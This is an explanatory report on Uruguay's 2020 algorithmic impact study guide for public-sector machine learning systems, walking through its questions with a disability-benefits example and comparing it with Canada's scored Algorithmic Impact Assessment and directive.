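# Uruguay's algorithmic impact study guide for public-sector AI

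## What the guide is and why AGESIC wrote it

The Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA), or algorithmic impact study, is a questionnaire for teams that use machine learning to build automated decision systems, meaning software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for electronic government and the information and knowledge society, published it in late 2020. A project team answers questions about what its system will decide, how long the effects will last, where the data come from, and what safeguards the team has planned. AGESIC modelled the EIA on the Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (the Canadian AIA), but gave it no points or risk levels. AGESIC recommends the study but does not require it.

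An algorithmic impact assessment is generally a structured study of how an automated system may affect the people subject to its decisions. The organisation behind the system usually carries it out, and it is most useful while the design can still change. AGESIC's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024), which advises public bodies, describes the aim as finding the risks and deciding how to treat them, taking into account the rules that apply. It also mentions that some countries have, to some degree, automated scoring bidders for public contracts and judging whether families qualify for social benefits.

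Uruguayan law separately requires a data protection impact assessment in certain cases, which deals with risks to personal data. This overlaps with an algorithmic impact assessment, which is meant to catch failures that can occur even when personal data is handled properly. For example, a benefits system could protect applicants' data and still turn away the wrong families.

### AGESIC and its powers in 2020

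Uruguay's parliament created AGESIC in 2005, through article 72 of Law 17.930, and the agency took its present name in 2007. It answers directly to the Presidency of the Republic and has technical autonomy. PNUD's *Agesic* (2025), an institutional history that Florencia Aguirre researched for the United Nations Development Programme, emphasises how many responsibilities Uruguay has concentrated there. Digital government policy, cybersecurity, digital health, access to information and data protection all sit within AGESIC or units attached to it, while other countries in the region tend to spread them over several institutions. The data protection regulator, for instance, depends on AGESIC for its budget but makes its technical decisions through its own council, on which AGESIC's executive director has one of three seats.

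Over other public bodies AGESIC had several sorts of influence. It advised them, wrote technical standards for them, monitored whether they complied, and ran systems that they shared, such as the state's fibre-optic network and the platform through which agencies exchange data. A 2015 decree, number 184/015, consolidated these responsibilities; a Presidencia document records that the same decree put AGESIC in charge of Trámites en Línea, the programme for moving official paperwork online. (PNUD's list of functions describes the agency in 2025, after later laws had added to it, so it is only an approximate picture of 2020.)

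Not every AGESIC document is binding. The agency drafted an information security policy in its early years, and it became binding in 2009, when the government ratified it by decree and required every ministry and the Presidency to adopt it. As PNUD recounts, a law of the same period also gave AGESIC the authority to oversee compliance with security policies. In the EIA guide, AGESIC cites no comparable decree and writes that it "offers" a model.

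AGESIC seems to have begun its AI work under its general mandate for digital government. It had no explicit instruction to design a national AI strategy for the public and private sectors until article 74 of Law 20.212 in November 2023.

### The strategy that called for impact analysis

The guide has its policy background in AGESIC's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2020), the AI Strategy for Digital Government. Its scope is narrow for a document with that sort of title. It concerns the state's own use of AI, in public services and internal processes, and its stated general objective is to promote and strengthen responsible use in the public administration. AGESIC arranged it under four pillars:

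- governance of AI in the public administration
- development of capacities for AI
- use and application of AI (the chapter itself bears the heading "Responsible use")
- digital citizenship and AI

Eight numbered objectives fall under these pillars, and two of them mention impact analysis. Objective II, under governance, commits AGESIC to define a model for governing AI in the administration and a framework for putting it into practice. The framework was to cover roles, responsibilities, procedures and decision-making, as well as "performance indicators and guidelines for impact analysis", in the official English wording of AGESIC's *AI Strategy for the Digital Government*. Objective VI, under responsible use, concerns algorithmic transparency and commits AGESIC to set standards and write guides for analysing the impact of the algorithms that the administration uses to make decisions, and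 for monitoring and auditing them.

Under Objective II, impact analysis is part of a system of governance in which somebody is responsible for acting on the result, whereas a good document could meet Objective VI, at least in part. The EIA seems to fit Objective VI much better. It gives a team questions to work through, but AGESIC did not name a body in it to receive the answers or decide what should follow from them.

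The strategy hints at why AGESIC thought such analysis necessary. It warns that AI systems can produce unexpected results that are hard to explain, so the administration would have to decide how much opacity to accept, and in which contexts, to get the benefits. AGESIC set no general limit, so the judgement has to be made for each system, and project teams need a method for making it.

### Two consultations and a long wait

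AGESIC consulted the public in two rounds. On 1 April 2019 it posted nine draft principles, including transparency, respect for human rights and privacy by design, as *Principios Generales sobre el uso de inteligencia artificial para el gobierno digital* (2019). It posted the proposed strategy on 14 May as *Propuesta de la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2019). *Public Consultation National Strategy of Artificial Intelligence for the Digital Government* (2019), a notice from Cuti, the Uruguayan chamber of information technology, gave 18 June as the closing date and listed approval of a final document as the last of four stages.

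The strategy's two passages on impact analysis were probably there from the start. Both are in another Spanish text of the strategy, AGESIC's *Estrategia de IA para el Gobierno Digital*, which appears to be the consultation draft. That text still has a garbled phrase in the fourth paragraph of page 10, where a commenter had reported an error, and it lacks the additions that AGESIC later told commenters it had made. None of the comments typed into the strategy's consultation page objected to either passage.

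Some commenters raised issues close to the guide's subject. DATA Uruguay, a civil-society organisation, feared that a loose reading of the transparency principle would produce "explanations" too thin for anyone to understand how an algorithm worked. It wanted open code and open training data. AGESIC replied that it had addressed this in the second line of Objective VI, which does promote open code and data in the revised strategy. DATA Uruguay also asked whether someone inside the agency concerned, AGESIC or an ethics committee for the whole state would make the judgement when a system raised an ethical dilemma. AGESIC left that question to the governance model, which it had yet to design. Another participant asked whether responsibility would fall on the developer, the algorithm or the company that had hired the developer. AGESIC answered that this was too much detail for a general strategy.

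These replies took more than a year. Until 10 September 2020, commenters had received only a standard note of thanks on the site. By then, a new government had taken office. DATA Uruguay had asked for deadlines and assigned responsibilities, and AGESIC told it that action plans were still being worked out with "the new authorities".

The exact date of adoption is unclear. AGESIC refers to a "final document" in its September replies, so it had apparently settled the text by then. The Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030*, the successor to the 2020 strategy, places the approval in 2020 but gives no day or month. The revised text does not settle the date, since its cover still carries the label "proposal for public consultation" and the version number 0.2. The order of events seems clear, since AGESIC answered the comments in September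 2020 and the first edition of the EIA is dated October 2020.

### Canada, Italy and the Digital 9

AGESIC assigned the strategy to a working group of its own staff from technology, law, sociology, medicine and other fields. Several governments had already published AI strategies, but AGESIC reads those of the United States, Finland and France as plans for developing AI nationally. Canada and Italy had concentrated on using AI to improve public services, which was also Uruguay's concern, so the group studied their working processes and documents and consulted the experts directly involved.

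The Digital 9 (D9), a group of national governments to which Uruguay belonged, was a second channel. In 2018 its members agreed on five objectives for their own use of AI. The first, according to the English version of the strategy, was to identify and measure the effects of that use, with tools that the members would develop and share. The third was to provide meaningful explanations of AI decisions and opportunities to review and challenge them. From 2019 a D9 working group exchanged knowledge on AI. According to AGESIC, its subjects included frameworks for responsible use, and impact analysis in the development of algorithms and models.

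This is good evidence of contact but not of copying. The Canadian AIA is not named in the strategy, and Canada does not appear in the guide at all, so a reader with only these two documents would not know where the questions came from. There is more direct evidence in AGESIC's *Formulario para nueva solución* (2021), a registration form for software named AIA-uruguay. AGESIC describes the software there as a modified version of the algorithmic impact assessment tool, with most of the changes in the translation into Spanish.

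### The document and its two editions

The guide has two editions. The first is an eleven-page PDF, AGESIC's *Preguntas para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)* (2020), marked "version 0.1" and "October 2020" on its cover. The second is a web page dated 18 November 2020, AGESIC's *Guía para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)* (2020). For the second edition, AGESIC changed "questions" to "guide" in the title and added a short summary and its emerging technologies desk's email address for queries. The introduction and the questions stayed the same.

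Both editions name AGESIC's information technology area (Área de Tecnologías de la Información) as the author. PNUD says this area investigates new technology for the state and encourages the use of standards and good practice. Neither edition lists the data protection regulator or any outside body as a co-author, although others may have helped.

AGESIC makes its case for the study in three short introductory paragraphs. It says that public bodies increasingly want to base decisions on evidence, and that they build computer systems that automate much of the work. AI algorithms can make those processes more effective and cheaper to run, but they also bring risks that need to be reduced. The EIA is meant to help by identifying the important aspects of a system and drawing attention to those that need more care. The introduction does not mention the strategy or either of its objectives. The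 link between the guide and the strategy is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one given their common author, matching subject and dates.

The guide is for project managers and the teams that lead machine learning projects. They are expected to fill in the questionnaire themselves, mostly by ticking boxes. AGESIC writes that it "would be desirable" to hold a session afterwards with all the participants to share, analyse and evaluate the results.

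The meeting matters because the guide has no key for turning answers into a verdict, and no other step in the procedure has anyone weigh them. A team that skips the meeting has only a completed form. AGESIC gives no instructions on who counts as a participant, whether the people affected by the system should attend, or what the group should do if the answers look bad. It also doesn't ask the team to send the form anywhere.

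AGESIC seems never to have revised the guide, although a version number like 0.1 normally marks a first draft. Its 2024 recommendations still direct public bodies to the 2020 guide, and no later edition has been found. AGESIC did broaden its description of the guide slightly. In 2020 it presented the EIA as a way to analyse systems that use machine learning. In the 2024 recommendations, which are addressed only to public bodies, AGESIC writes that the guide can help any public or private organisation understand how such systems affect people, and that it is not only for AI systems.

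## What the questionnaire asks, part by part

AGESIC's questionnaire has 48 questions, plus a short free-text description of the project. The first 24 cover the system, its data and the people the team plans to consult. The other 24 cover safeguards, and 16 of those concern procedural fairness, meaning whether a person can find out who made a decision and why, and can challenge it. Of the 48 questions, 37 are yes-or-no.

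| Part | Questions | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | 1 | list of options |
| Social impact | 4 | yes or no |
| System capabilities | 1 | list of options |
| Explainability | 1 | yes or no |
| Type of decision | 1 | list of options |
| Impact of the decision | 6 | three yes or no, three on a four-step scale |
| Origin of the data | 6 | three yes or no, three on who controls or collected the data |
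| Type of data | 2 | one yes or no, one list of options |
| People consulted | 2 | one list of options, one yes or no |
| Data quality | 8 | yes or no |
| Procedural fairness | 16 | yes or no |
| Total | 48 | 37 yes or no |

AGESIC does not explain why it asks any of these questions, so readers have to infer the risk behind each one. To make this easier, suppose a social security agency has a backlog of applications for disability benefit. A team trains a machine learning model on past decisions and uses it to rank new applications by how likely they are to qualify. Officials review the applications in that order and still decide each case.

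### The project and the kind of system

The team first describes the project's main features and aims in about 300 words of plain language. It then ticks its reasons for introducing machine learning. The options are a backlog of work, better decisions overall, lower transaction costs in existing programmes, a current computer system that does work people could not do in a reasonable time, innovative approaches, and "other".

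The benefits team would tick the backlog as its motive, which is respectable, but a team under pressure to clear cases may count speed as success even if the ranking is poor. A team that ticked only "innovative approaches" should probably worry more, because it has named no problem for the software to solve. AGESIC does not ask whether the team considered another remedy, such as hiring more officials.

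Four yes-or-no questions on social impact follow:

- Will the project face intense public scrutiny, for instance over privacy, or frequent litigation?
- Are users in this sector particularly sensitive to the system's impact?
- Does the team consider the system's decisions to have a high social impact?
- Will the project greatly affect the number of staff or their roles?

The benefits team should answer yes to at least the second and third. The third comes oddly early, because answering it requires the conclusion that an impact study is supposed to help a team reach, and AGESIC does not define "high". *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, the OECD's survey of Latin American and Caribbean governments, lists this part among those that help teams judge whether an algorithm might treat people unfairly. That reading is generous, because none of the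 four questions mentions fairness or asks which groups could lose out.

The team next selects what the system can do from a list: image and object recognition, text and speech analysis, risk assessment, content generation, process optimisation with workflow automation, and "other". These capabilities fail in different ways, so the answer gives a first idea of which errors to look for. Software that ranks applications would come under risk assessment, which AGESIC defines as finding patterns in very large data sets and recommending courses of action, or in some cases triggering them.

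AGESIC defines "content generation" as analysing large data sets to categorise, process, classify, personalise and provide specific content for specific contexts. This fits a website that chooses which pages to show a visitor much better than a model that writes text, which is what the term suggests now. AGESIC's 2024 recommendations list generative AI separately among the technologies that agencies should report, but the 2020 questionnaire has no such option.

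The gap goes beyond the label, because no later question deals with content the system invents. If the benefits team added a language model to summarise each applicant's medical file, the summary could include a diagnosis that isn't in the file, and an official in a hurry could rely on it. Even the question on recording the system's output covers only recommendations and decisions, and a summary is arguably neither.

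The questionnaire has one question on explainability, which asks whether the algorithmic process will be hard to interpret or explain. A yes should worry the benefits team, because an official who can't see why an application ranks low has little basis for disagreeing with the ranking. Even so, the EIA goes further here than Uruguay's AI principles, which the OECD notes cover transparency but don't mention explainability. AGESIC does not specify who should be able to understand the explanation, though a data scientist, a benefits official and an applicant would need quite different ones.

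The team then ticks the field to which the decision belongs: health services, economic interests, social assistance, access and mobility, licences and permits, or "other". AGESIC gives disability allowance as its example of social assistance, so the benefits team's choice is clear. The choice doesn't change the rest of the form, so a team that automates minor permits answers the same questions.

### What the decision does to people

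Three of the six questions on impact concern the human role. AGESIC asks whether the system will only be used to help make decisions in the context of the project, whether it will replace a decision that a person would otherwise make, and whether it will automate or replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion. The risk is that software takes over a judgement for which an official is supposed to answer. (The first question is ambiguous, since "only" could apply to helping or to this one project.)

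The benefits team would probably answer yes, no and no, because an official still makes every decision, but these answers may be wrong. The software now sets the order in which officials open applications, which staff used to choose themselves or set by date. If officials can review only some of the applications each month, an applicant ranked near the bottom waits, perhaps for a long time, even though nobody has refused the application. A careful team would therefore ask whether the ranking is itself a decision, a question the form does not include.

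The other three questions have graded answers. The team rates effects as reversible, probably reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. It also rates whether they are brief, last for months or sometimes longer, last for years, or mostly have no time limit. It rates the impact on the health and well-being of individuals or communities as low or nil, moderate, high or very high. The questions on duration and well-being are the only ones in the questionnaire for which AGESIC asks the team to justify its answers.

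The benefits team's answers here also depend largely on what it takes "the decision" to be. A wrongful refusal could affect somebody for years. A low place in the queue can also do lasting harm, even though it may seem brief and reversible, because several months without income can leave a person in debt or without treatment, and paying the benefit later may not undo that. The form also has no scale for financial harm, so the team would have to fit lost income, the most direct effect of a mistake in this example, under well-being.

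If the team takes the more cautious view and answers "difficult to reverse", "years" and "very high", it has described a system that could do serious and lasting harm, and it should want strong safeguards before going further. But the form has no instruction to add safeguards, seek approval or stop. The next question is whether the system will use personal information.

The OECD cites four questions from this part as examples of how the EIA gets teams to discuss the role of humans, but it concedes that the model does not specify what that role should be.

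### The data and the people consulted

In the questions on the origin of the data, AGESIC asks whether the system will use personal information, who controls the data, whether the data come from several sources, and whether the system will connect to other computer systems. It also asks who collected the training data and who collected the data that the system will process in use. The options for these last two questions are the team's own organisation, another area of government, and a foreign government or non-governmental third party.

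More sources and connections generally mean more chances for a leak or a mismatched record, and data from outside are harder to check. The benefits team would use medical and income records, so it should answer yes to the question about personal information and probably yes to the one about several sources.

The system is trained on the agency's own past decisions, so the agency would answer "your organisation" when asked who collected the data. That looks like the safest answer on the list. If officials used to undervalue psychiatric conditions, for example, the model could learn to do the same, and knowing who collected the data would not reveal this. AGESIC does not ask what the data were originally for, or whether they represent the people the system will assess.

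Two questions concern unstructured data, meaning material such as audio, free text, images and video that is not organized into fields. A doctor's letter, for example, may hold the most important facts in an application, but software can misread it, and it is harder to check than a date of birth.

The team next ticks which internal colleagues it will involve, from a list that includes strategic planning, data governance, legal services, access to information, communications and customer relations. The last question, answered yes or no, is about involving outsiders such as civil society, universities and industry, with space to describe them. These questions are presumably meant to catch problems that a technical team would overlook. In the benefits example, the obvious people to consult are disabled applicants and the organisations that represent them, but a team that had spoken only to its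 software supplier could truthfully answer yes. No question covers what the people consulted said or what the team changed as a result.

### Data quality

AGESIC puts the remaining questions under a heading about measures to reduce and mitigate risk. The first of the eight questions on data quality is about bias testing, which means checking whether data would lead a system to treat some group systematically worse. The benefits team could take past applicants who qualified and see whether those with psychiatric conditions rank lower than those with physical ones. But AGESIC only asks whether the team has documented processes for testing data sets, so a team could answer yes before running any tests, or after a test that showed severe bias.

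The question on gender-based analysis is garbled. Read literally, it is about whether the team will do this analysis "in addition to the data". The Canadian question, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), is about a "Gender-based Analysis Plus" of the data, so the Spanish is probably a mistranslation of "Plus". In Canada, "Plus" extends the analysis to characteristics such as age and disability. A benefits team that followed the Spanish wording might compare men with women without comparing applicants with different disabilities.

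Three other questions are about documenting how the team resolved problems with the data, managing the risk of outdated or unreliable data, and assigning responsibility for the system's design, development, maintenance and improvement. The final three are about publication and follow the questions on data problems, gender analysis and outdated data. Publication would let outsiders check the team's work. No publication question is specifically about bias testing, though the team could read the first of the three as covering it.

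None of the eight questions, and no other question in the form, covers how often the system gets things wrong. This seems a serious omission, because the benefits team could have tidy, current and well-documented data and still have a model that ranks many eligible people at the bottom.

### Procedural fairness

Seven of the 16 questions on procedural fairness mention the audit trail, a record of what a system recommended or decided, when, and under whose authority. An applicant who complains about a long wait needs somebody to be able to reconstruct what happened to the application. AGESIC asks whether the trail will:

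- identify the authority, or delegated authority, named in legislation (question 1)
- record every recommendation or decision by the system (2)
- identify all key decision points (3)
- clearly set out all of the system's decision points (6)
- help to generate a notice of the decision, including a statement of reasons (7)
- show who the authorised decision-maker is (8)
- form part of the process for recording changes to the system's operation or performance (14)

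Questions 3 and 6 are nearly the same. The "key" points may be a smaller set, but then a yes to question 6 makes question 3 unnecessary. Question 14 also overlaps with question 5, which covers keeping a detailed log of all changes to the model and the system. The repetition wastes little time, but it lets a team with one good logging system answer yes many times. AGESIC's 2024 recommendations are clearer. They call for records that let people trace the processes, teams, actions and decisions that involve the system, and advise agencies to identify what affects its behaviour.

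Question 9 is whether the system can list reasons for its decisions or recommendations when necessary. The form does not connect this question to the earlier one on explainability, but the benefits team should reread its earlier answer here. If the model is hard to interpret and the software still produces a list of reasons, the team needs to know whether those reasons actually determined the ranking.

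AGESIC asks whether there is a planned or established process for "users" who want to challenge the decision. The previous question uses the same word for those who can give feedback on the system. But the users of the ranking software are officials, not the applicants who might want to appeal. An appeal against refusal would also do little to help somebody still waiting in the queue, who may not know that software put them there. No question covers whether people are told that an automated system handled their case.

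Question 13 is whether the system allows manual override, which lets a person set aside its output. In the benefits team's case, an official could use it to move an urgent application up the list. The lack of an override would be alarming, but having one is only mildly reassuring, because an official has to see an application before moving it up, and officials see those at the bottom last.

AGESIC also asks whether the team has checked that key decisions comply with the relevant law, policy or procedure, and whether it has a process for granting, monitoring and revoking access. The last two questions concern a privacy impact assessment and privacy by design. The assessment overlaps with the data protection study that Uruguayan law sometimes requires. Digital Watch's *Uruguay’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for Digital Government*, a summary of the 2020 strategy, explains privacy by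 design as protecting privacy from the design stage. The benefits team might, for instance, remove names and addresses before training the model.

### How much the answers can reveal

The project team assesses its own project and usually wants it to go ahead. It can give reassuring answers without lying, either by taking the milder reading of an ambiguous question or by answering yes based only on a plan, since many of the questions are in the future tense. The team doesn't have to attach test results or documents. In Canada, departments should be ready to supply documentary evidence on request, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

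A written answer would help even without evidence, because it gives readers more to question than a ticked "yes". In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning tool used in employment insurance, officials had to describe how they would keep the system to its purpose. They mentioned random manual checks of claims where they expected no change in benefit. A reader can ask how many claims they check and what they find.

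The finished form is also awkward to read because a yes is a warning on some questions, such as social impact, and a good sign on others, such as manual override, and AGESIC does not mark which is which. Someone who skims the form for noes will miss most of the warnings in the first half.

AGESIC could fairly reply that it meant the form to get teams discussing their answers, not to certify anything. In 2024 it described the guide as a tool for "identification and reflection". Short questions have advantages for that purpose. A team can answer them early, when an appeal route or an override is still fairly easy to add, and a single "no" gives the team something definite to discuss. The benefits team, for example, might well discover that nobody had thought about appeals.

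This is a good answer to the complaint that the form proves nothing, but a weaker one to the complaint about missing questions, because a meeting about the results will tend to stick to what the form covers. The benefits team could spend an hour on its audit trail and never ask how many eligible applicants the model ranked last.

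## How Canada's scored test became an unscored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments answer many of the same questions in the AIA, but software scores their answers and converts the total into one of four impact levels, so they don't need a meeting to work out the overall result. The level determines which safeguards a department must have. AGESIC adopted much of the questionnaire but left out the scoring, the impact levels and the safeguards tied to them.

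### How the score works

Each scored answer is worth a set number of points. In an example from *aia-eia-js*, the Government of Canada's public code project for the tool, "Yes" is worth three points and "No" is worth none. Answers to risk questions add to a raw impact score, while answers about safeguards, such as an appeal process, add to a separate mitigation score. In the version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described in May 2026, 65 risk questions are worth a total of up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions a total of up to 77.

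The level follows from these two scores:

1. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the software deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
2. The result, called the current score, becomes a percentage of the maximum raw score.
3. A percentage up to 25 means level I, 26 to 50 means level II, 51 to 75 means level III, and anything higher means level IV.

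A system with a raw score of 56% of the maximum, or about 95 points, is at level III. If the team has at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the software multiplies 56% by 0.85, and the result, 47.6%, puts the system at level II. With 61 mitigation points the system stays at level III, so the answer to a single safeguard question can change its level.

The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is not far above a boundary. A system with a raw score of 65% stays at level III however good its safeguards are. The range of scores the deduction can affect is widest at the top, where a system with a raw score of 88% can still drop from level IV to level III.

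The Secretariat applied the same rule in an earlier version, with maximum scores of 126 and 46. The first prototype had about 57 questions and instead scored five criteria separately, including data management and complexity, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, which dates from when the directive was still a proposal. AGESIC probably worked from the later design, because its registration form for AIA-uruguay cites the documentation of *aia-eia-js*.

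### What each level requires

The level matters because of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a mandatory policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. It took effect in April 2019. A department must complete the assessment before a system goes into production, publish the result and apply the safeguards for its level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which came out five months after AGESIC's guide, sets these requirements:

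| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | none | one expert, or a journal article | one expert, or a journal article | two experts, or a journal article |
| Public notice | none | plain-language notice | notice and published details of the system | notice and published details of the system |
| Final decision by a person | no | no | yes | yes |
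| Explanation | general, for common results | individual, with each refusal | individual, with each refusal | individual, with each refusal |
| Staff training | none | documentation | documentation and courses | recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Backup plan | no | no | yes | yes |
| Approval to operate | none | none | the department's top official | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must have a process for testing data for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. A 2023 amendment also required departments to publish their peer reviews, or at least a summary.

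The drop from 56% to 47.6% therefore lifts major requirements. A person no longer has to make the final decision, the department's top official no longer has to approve the system, and the department no longer needs a backup plan. The drop came from a high total score for safeguards, but a team can reach that total without having the particular safeguards that are no longer required.

The lowest level, level I, has light requirements. In the Government of Canada's published assessment, the machine learning tool for employment insurance discussed earlier has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its current score is also 30, so it got no deduction, but it was at level I anyway and needed no peer review or public notice.

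### What AGESIC kept, reworded and dropped

The Canadian questionnaire was growing when AGESIC adapted it. An early version had about 60 questions, according to *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, in the trade publication Research Money. Hernández later counted 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation in *Public Policies and Artificial Intelligence*, a list of good practices from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales.

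Under Canada's classification, which counts consultation as mitigation, 22 of the 48 questions in AGESIC's guide are about risk and 26 are about mitigation. The guide has less than half as many risk questions as the Canadian version Hernández describes, but more than half as many mitigation questions. The comparison is rough because that version may be a year or more newer than the guide, but AGESIC seems to have cut mainly risk questions.

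| Subject | Canadian AIA | AGESIC's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of content generation | present | translated almost word for word |
| Who collected the training data | present | kept |
| Audit trail of decisions | present | kept |
| Reversibility and duration of effects | present | kept, with four steps each |
| Vulnerable clients | "particularly vulnerable" | reworded as "particularly sensitive" |
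| Effects on health and well-being | rated | rated |
| Effects on rights | rated | dropped |
| Effects on economic interests | rated | dropped |
| Effects on ecosystems | rated | dropped |
| The algorithm | two questions in an earlier version | one question |
| Weights, total, thresholds and levels | present | dropped |

Some of the changes are harmless. Research Money quotes an early Canadian question about whether the system enables "override of human decisions". That wording is presumably a mistake, since the safeguard is a person overriding the system, which is what AGESIC's question covers.

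The change to the question on vulnerable clients is more awkward. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) includes the wording "Are clients in this line of business particularly vulnerable?" AGESIC's question, which seems to be based on it, asks whether users in the sector are "particularly sensitive" to the system's impact. Sensitive users aren't necessarily vulnerable. For example, a company may complain loudly about a late permit without being vulnerable. A team that judged sensitivity by the complaints it expected would misjudge a homeless applicant who is very vulnerable but never complains.

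The most serious loss is that AGESIC has the team rate only effects on health and well-being. Canada's 2021 directive also defines its levels by effects on rights, economic interests, and the sustainability of ecosystems. Rights and economic interests were already part of Canada's early score, according to Research Money, so AGESIC did not omit them because Canada added them later. The environmental criterion is in the March 2021 edition and may well be as old as the other two.

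AGESIC's list of decision types includes border crossings, where software that wrongly flags a traveller could restrict that person's freedom of movement without affecting anyone's health. The team assessing the software could truthfully rate its health impact as "low or nil".

AGESIC's guide also has only one question about the algorithm, on explainability. The Canadian question it left out was probably whether the algorithm is a trade secret. A supplier that treats its model as secret may refuse to let the agency inspect it, even if the model is simple. Canada's directive separately requires the government to keep a right to access and test proprietary systems. A Uruguayan team could finish the guide without noticing that its contract gives it no such right.

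Uruguay's guide also has a narrower scope. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules. AGESIC presented its guide in 2020 as a tool for machine learning systems, although a badly written rule in a benefits calculator can also cause wrongful refusals.

AGESIC kept traces of the Canadian levels in its four answers on reversibility, which use nearly the same words as the Canadian directive's descriptions of the effects typical of levels I to IV. In Canada, these answers feed a calculation. AGESIC's published guide has no weights, total, thresholds or levels, so no answer triggers a duty.

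The two questionnaires have since become less alike. Canada's now has 106 questions and covers effects on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It also covers how well a system performs for clients with different personal characteristics, which is close to the question about errors that AGESIC's guide lacks.

### AIA-uruguay, the scored version

Around January 2021, a few months after publishing the guide, AGESIC filed the registration form for AIA-uruguay, its modified copy of the Canadian software. On the form, AGESIC lists the main functions as a survey, weighting and final results. The copy therefore seems to have kept the scoring, and AGESIC probably chose to leave it out of the guide.

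The form lists the Government of Canada as the developer and AGESIC's emerging technologies division as the maintainer. It dates the software to 2019, but this may be the date of the Canadian original. The entry for time in production is a dash, which may mean that nobody had yet put the software to use. This is weak evidence, because whoever filled in the form also left other fields empty, including the technical contact.

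The form has space for the GitHub accounts that would get access to a new code repository, and it names one account with write access. AGESIC chose the GNU Affero General Public License, which requires anyone who offers a modified version online to make its source code available to users. No public repository for AIA-uruguay has turned up, nor has a completed assessment or any other sign of use. Wide use would probably have left some trace, but a private trial inside AGESIC might not have.

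AGESIC does not explain why it published the guide without scores. The most likely reason is that Uruguay had no requirements tied to impact levels. Canada's directive lists what a department must do if its system is rated Level III, for example, but a Uruguayan team would have received a score with no instructions for acting on it. The weights in Canada's test also reflect Canadian judgements about which risks matter most, and AGESIC would have had to adopt those judgements or make its own.

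### The Canadian record

Canada's tool also had a slow start, even though it was scored and mandatory. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report from a review that began in 2022, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five assessments published since April 2019. They attributed the low number partly to the pandemic and partly to the directive's scope, which covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive. Possible penalties ranged from extra training to fines for individuals, but the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

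The government has since published a much longer list of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the federal AI register of November 2025, from 42 institutions. The ratio of five to 409, about 1%, is not a compliance rate because the two figures are more than two years apart, and no official total of published assessments for late 2025 was found. The register also includes early projects, while the directive covers only systems in production. A system needs an assessment only if it makes or supports an administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as one that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

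A system that only officials use can still shape decisions about the public, as the disability ranking tool imagined earlier would. The finding by Das and colleagues that 86% of the systems are for internal use is therefore not a good reason to narrow the comparison. The fields they list from the register include each system's users, developer and data sources, but not its impact level, so readers cannot easily tell from the register which systems need an assessment and lack one. Das and colleagues warn that this sort of disclosure could become a "performative compliance exercise".

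The Secretariat evidently had doubts about compliance too. In the 2024 review, it set out to "increase and verify" compliance, and proposed that a senior official sign off each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as review them. Older systems had longer to comply, and *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for AI risk management in Canada, gives their deadline as 24 June 2026. The November 2025 register is therefore too early to show whether the stricter rules worked.

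### Is a score worth having?

The case for a score is that it takes one choice away from the project team. A team at level III can't opt out of having a person make the final decision. It may meet that requirement badly, but it can't claim it wasn't told about it.

One objection to the Canadian test is that it relies on self-assessment, as the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that reviews AI governance tools, points out. The instructions add to the problem by telling a team that doesn't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is strict on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it rewards ignorance, because a team that hasn't found out how bad an effect would be gets fewer points than one that has found out and says so.

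The software also makes it easy to adjust answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a team can run the questionnaire repeatedly, see a detailed breakdown of its score, and keep its drafts on its own computer. A team that scores 52% could find out which answer to soften. Whether departments do this is unknown. Publication offers some protection because outsiders can challenge an answer that looks too mild, but they see only the final version.

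Adding up points causes a different problem, even if every team answers honestly. In the 2026 version, questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. A system with the maximum score for project risk, type of decision and impact, but no points for its data, algorithm or technical design, would have 82 of 169 points, or 48.5%. That would put it at level II, and the directive as it stood in 2021 would let it make final decisions without a person. A real system is unlikely to score like this, but the example shows that the weights contain a judgement about how far low-risk data can make up for severe harm. A team that sees only "level II" may never notice that judgement.

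AGESIC's form has no threshold, so teams can't aim for a score just below it. A team can treat one irreversible effect as decisive, whatever its other answers are, or ignore that effect entirely. Hernández calls the guide a "simple, useful tool", which is fair for teams that already want to be careful, but the teams whose projects most need limits are the least likely to set them.

Canada's levels don't specify how good a safeguard has to be, either. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people putting it into practice had wanted to know "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one (testimony on openparliament.ca). For example, the directive requires a bias test but sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

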